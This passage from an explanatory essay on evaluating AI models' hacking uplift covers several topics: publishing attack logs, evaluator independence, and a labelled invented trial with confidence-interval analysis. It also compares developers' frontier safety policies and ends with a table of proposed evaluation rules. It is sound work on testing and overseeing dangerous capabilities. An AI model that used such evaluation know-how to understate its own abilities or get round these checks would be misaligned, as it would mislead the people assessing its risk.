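Mamun and colleagues released the complete logs of both intrusions, so readers can check the score by examining each of the model's verdicts. But a log of a successful attack may also serve as instructions and end up in the training data of later models. For a more dangerous attack, the testers could publish each participant's progress by stage and give the full logs only to vetted researchers.

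### Let somebody else choose the results

A developer should be able to correct errors and remove dangerous details from a report, but it shouldn't decide which groups or outcomes appear. Cisco and Check Point kept their results out of MITRE's 2023 round, and OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5. Readers can't be sure that nobody hides anything in such cases, even if nobody does.

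An outside evaluator needs money, secure computers and early access to the model, and the developer may have to delay a release. The evaluator may soften its conclusions if it depends on the developer for future work. Government funding, or a fund that several developers pay into, would reduce this problem, but the evaluator would still need access to the model.

### An invented trial with 20 novices per group

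Suppose researchers randomly assign 80 novices to four groups of 20. Two groups attack a range whose planted attack path is public, and the other two attack an altered version. On each range, one group can use an AI model and the other has only ordinary tools and internet access.

| Range | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published path | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 35 points |
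| Altered version | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 15 points |

The 20-point gap may exist because the model already knew the published path. If so, the 35 points partly measure its memory and overstate how much it would help against an unfamiliar network. They would still be relevant to some real attacks, since criminals often use publicly described flaws.

Another explanation is that the altered range was harder, since novices without the model also did worse there. The model multiplied the success rate by 4.5 on the published path and by 4 on the altered one, so the uplift is almost the same as a ratio. A model with no information about the published path could produce these results if it made success about four times as likely on both ranges.

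The logs could help separate these explanations. If the model sent people straight to the right computer before they had found any evidence about that computer, its advice was probably based on prior information about the path.

The gap could also be luck. For groups of 20 with success rates p₁ and p₀, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the uplift is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/20 + p₀(1 − p₀)/20).

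This gives about 10 to 60 points for the published path and −5 to 35 points for the altered range. The formula is rough with so few successes, but an exact test leads to similar conclusions, with p-values of about .03 and .34. The researchers have fair evidence of uplift on the published path and little on the altered range. On the altered range, the uplift would have been 5 points instead of 15 if one of the four novices who succeeded with the model had failed and one more had succeeded without it.

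The gap in uplift between the ranges is even less certain, because it combines the errors of all four groups. Its interval runs from about −12 to 52 points, so the researchers can't conclude that uplift was lower on the altered range. A trial would need about 107 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 20 points.

The researchers should publish both results. A developer that wanted to advertise its model could quote only the 35 points, while one that wanted to avoid extra safeguards could say that the altered range showed no significant uplift.

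### Adding the model alone and experts

Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without AI to experts and to models working alone. A hacking trial could use the same groups and add experts who have the model. Suppose the researchers add these groups to the trial on the altered range. The results in this example are again invented.

| Attacker | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
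| Novices | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Experts | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Model alone | – | 8 of 20 |

The model succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts alone but only 4 of 20 with novices, who may have interrupted it too early or sent it in the wrong direction. A novice who gave it the goal and left it running might succeed 40% of the time, for an uplift of 35 points instead of 15. If so, the trial measured what these novices got from the model, which was less than they could have got. But with so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck.

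The experts also gained 15 points, but this raised their score by a factor of only 1.3. Novices with the model remained well behind experts without it, so in this example AI hasn't replaced expertise. A government worried about a large number of new attackers would look mainly at the novices' results, while one worried about foreign intelligence services would look at the experts'.

Experts are hard to recruit, and their time is expensive. Running the model more times is cheap by comparison, but it only makes the estimate of the model's own success rate more precise.

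### What developers' policies require

The Frontier Model Forum finds broad agreement on two thresholds for dangerous hacking ability. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack by itself. An uplift trial tests for the first, while a goal-only test of the model alone is enough for the second.

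Its report lists controlled trials as one method among several and recommends basing decisions on many kinds of evidence. It also suggests checking whether a model does certain difficult tasks, such as finding new flaws or planning attacks, significantly better than other available resources. But it doesn't define "significant" and says developers must use their judgement. In the invented trial, two developers could disagree about whether 15 points is significant while both following the guidance.

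Such trials seem to be rare. The forum's list of public hacking evaluations, which is not comprehensive, has more than 40 entries. Only two include an uplift study, and both are Meta's 2024 reports on Llama 3.

Most policies focus on low-skilled attackers. Microsoft's is a partial exception, since its highest risk level also covers a model that helps well-resourced experts attack hardened targets. A trial with only novices could not test that part of the threshold.

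Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the formula for uplift. Its hacking threshold is "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google tries to give models suitable harnesses and computing budgets in its tests, but the framework doesn't require a trial with people.

When Google decides whether it can release a model that has reached the threshold, it may also consider what other public models can do, which adds a second baseline. Suppose another 20 novices in the invented trial used an older public model on the altered range, and 3 succeeded. The new model's uplift would be 15 percentage points compared with no AI but only 5 compared with the older model. Google's threshold concerns the 15-point uplift, but its release decision can also take the 5-point uplift into account.

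Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no row for hacking in its table of capability thresholds, although the forum's January table still listed one for the company. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It promises to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with the evidence behind its conclusions.

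Anthropic must have an outsider review a report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, can also ask for a review. A model dangerous only for hacking would not trigger the automatic requirement. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism, but Anthropic selects them, with the trust's approval, and writes the report they review.

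OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two relevant levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets "given only a high level desired goal". A test that gave the model a plan could not show that it meets the second criterion.

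OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and by September it had concluded that the model had. Its evidence came from benchmarks and expert assessments, including attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI describes no trial comparing people with and without Astra. It didn't need one for this decision, because both conditions for Critical concern what a model can do without human help. But High partly depends on whether a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, which requires a comparison with what attackers can already do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework.

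### Which rules are already in use

All six design rules have some precedent, but mostly outside uplift trials.

| Rule | Existing practice | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the score in advance | MITRE sets the substeps before testing, and Hong and colleagues registered their biology trial | An agreed size for "significant" uplift |
| Hold back altered versions | OpenAI built a newer set of flaws for Astra | Matched secret ranges in trials with people |
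| Include normal activity and defenders | MITRE adds harmless activity, and some ranges have AI defenders | Live defenders in hacking uplift trials |
| Report every harness, budget and retry | AISI reports budgets and numbers of runs for some tests | The same details from every developer |
| Publish logs | Mamun and colleagues released theirs | A standard way to share logs from more dangerous tests |
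| Let an outsider choose the results | Anthropic requires outside review in some cases | Outside control over which hacking results appear |

Developers could set the scoring rules in advance and report every attempt almost immediately, since both mainly require paperwork. Altering the ranges and adding live defenders requires a larger budget. Letting an outsider choose which results to report may be the hardest rule to adopt, because a developer would have to give up control over findings that could delay its product.
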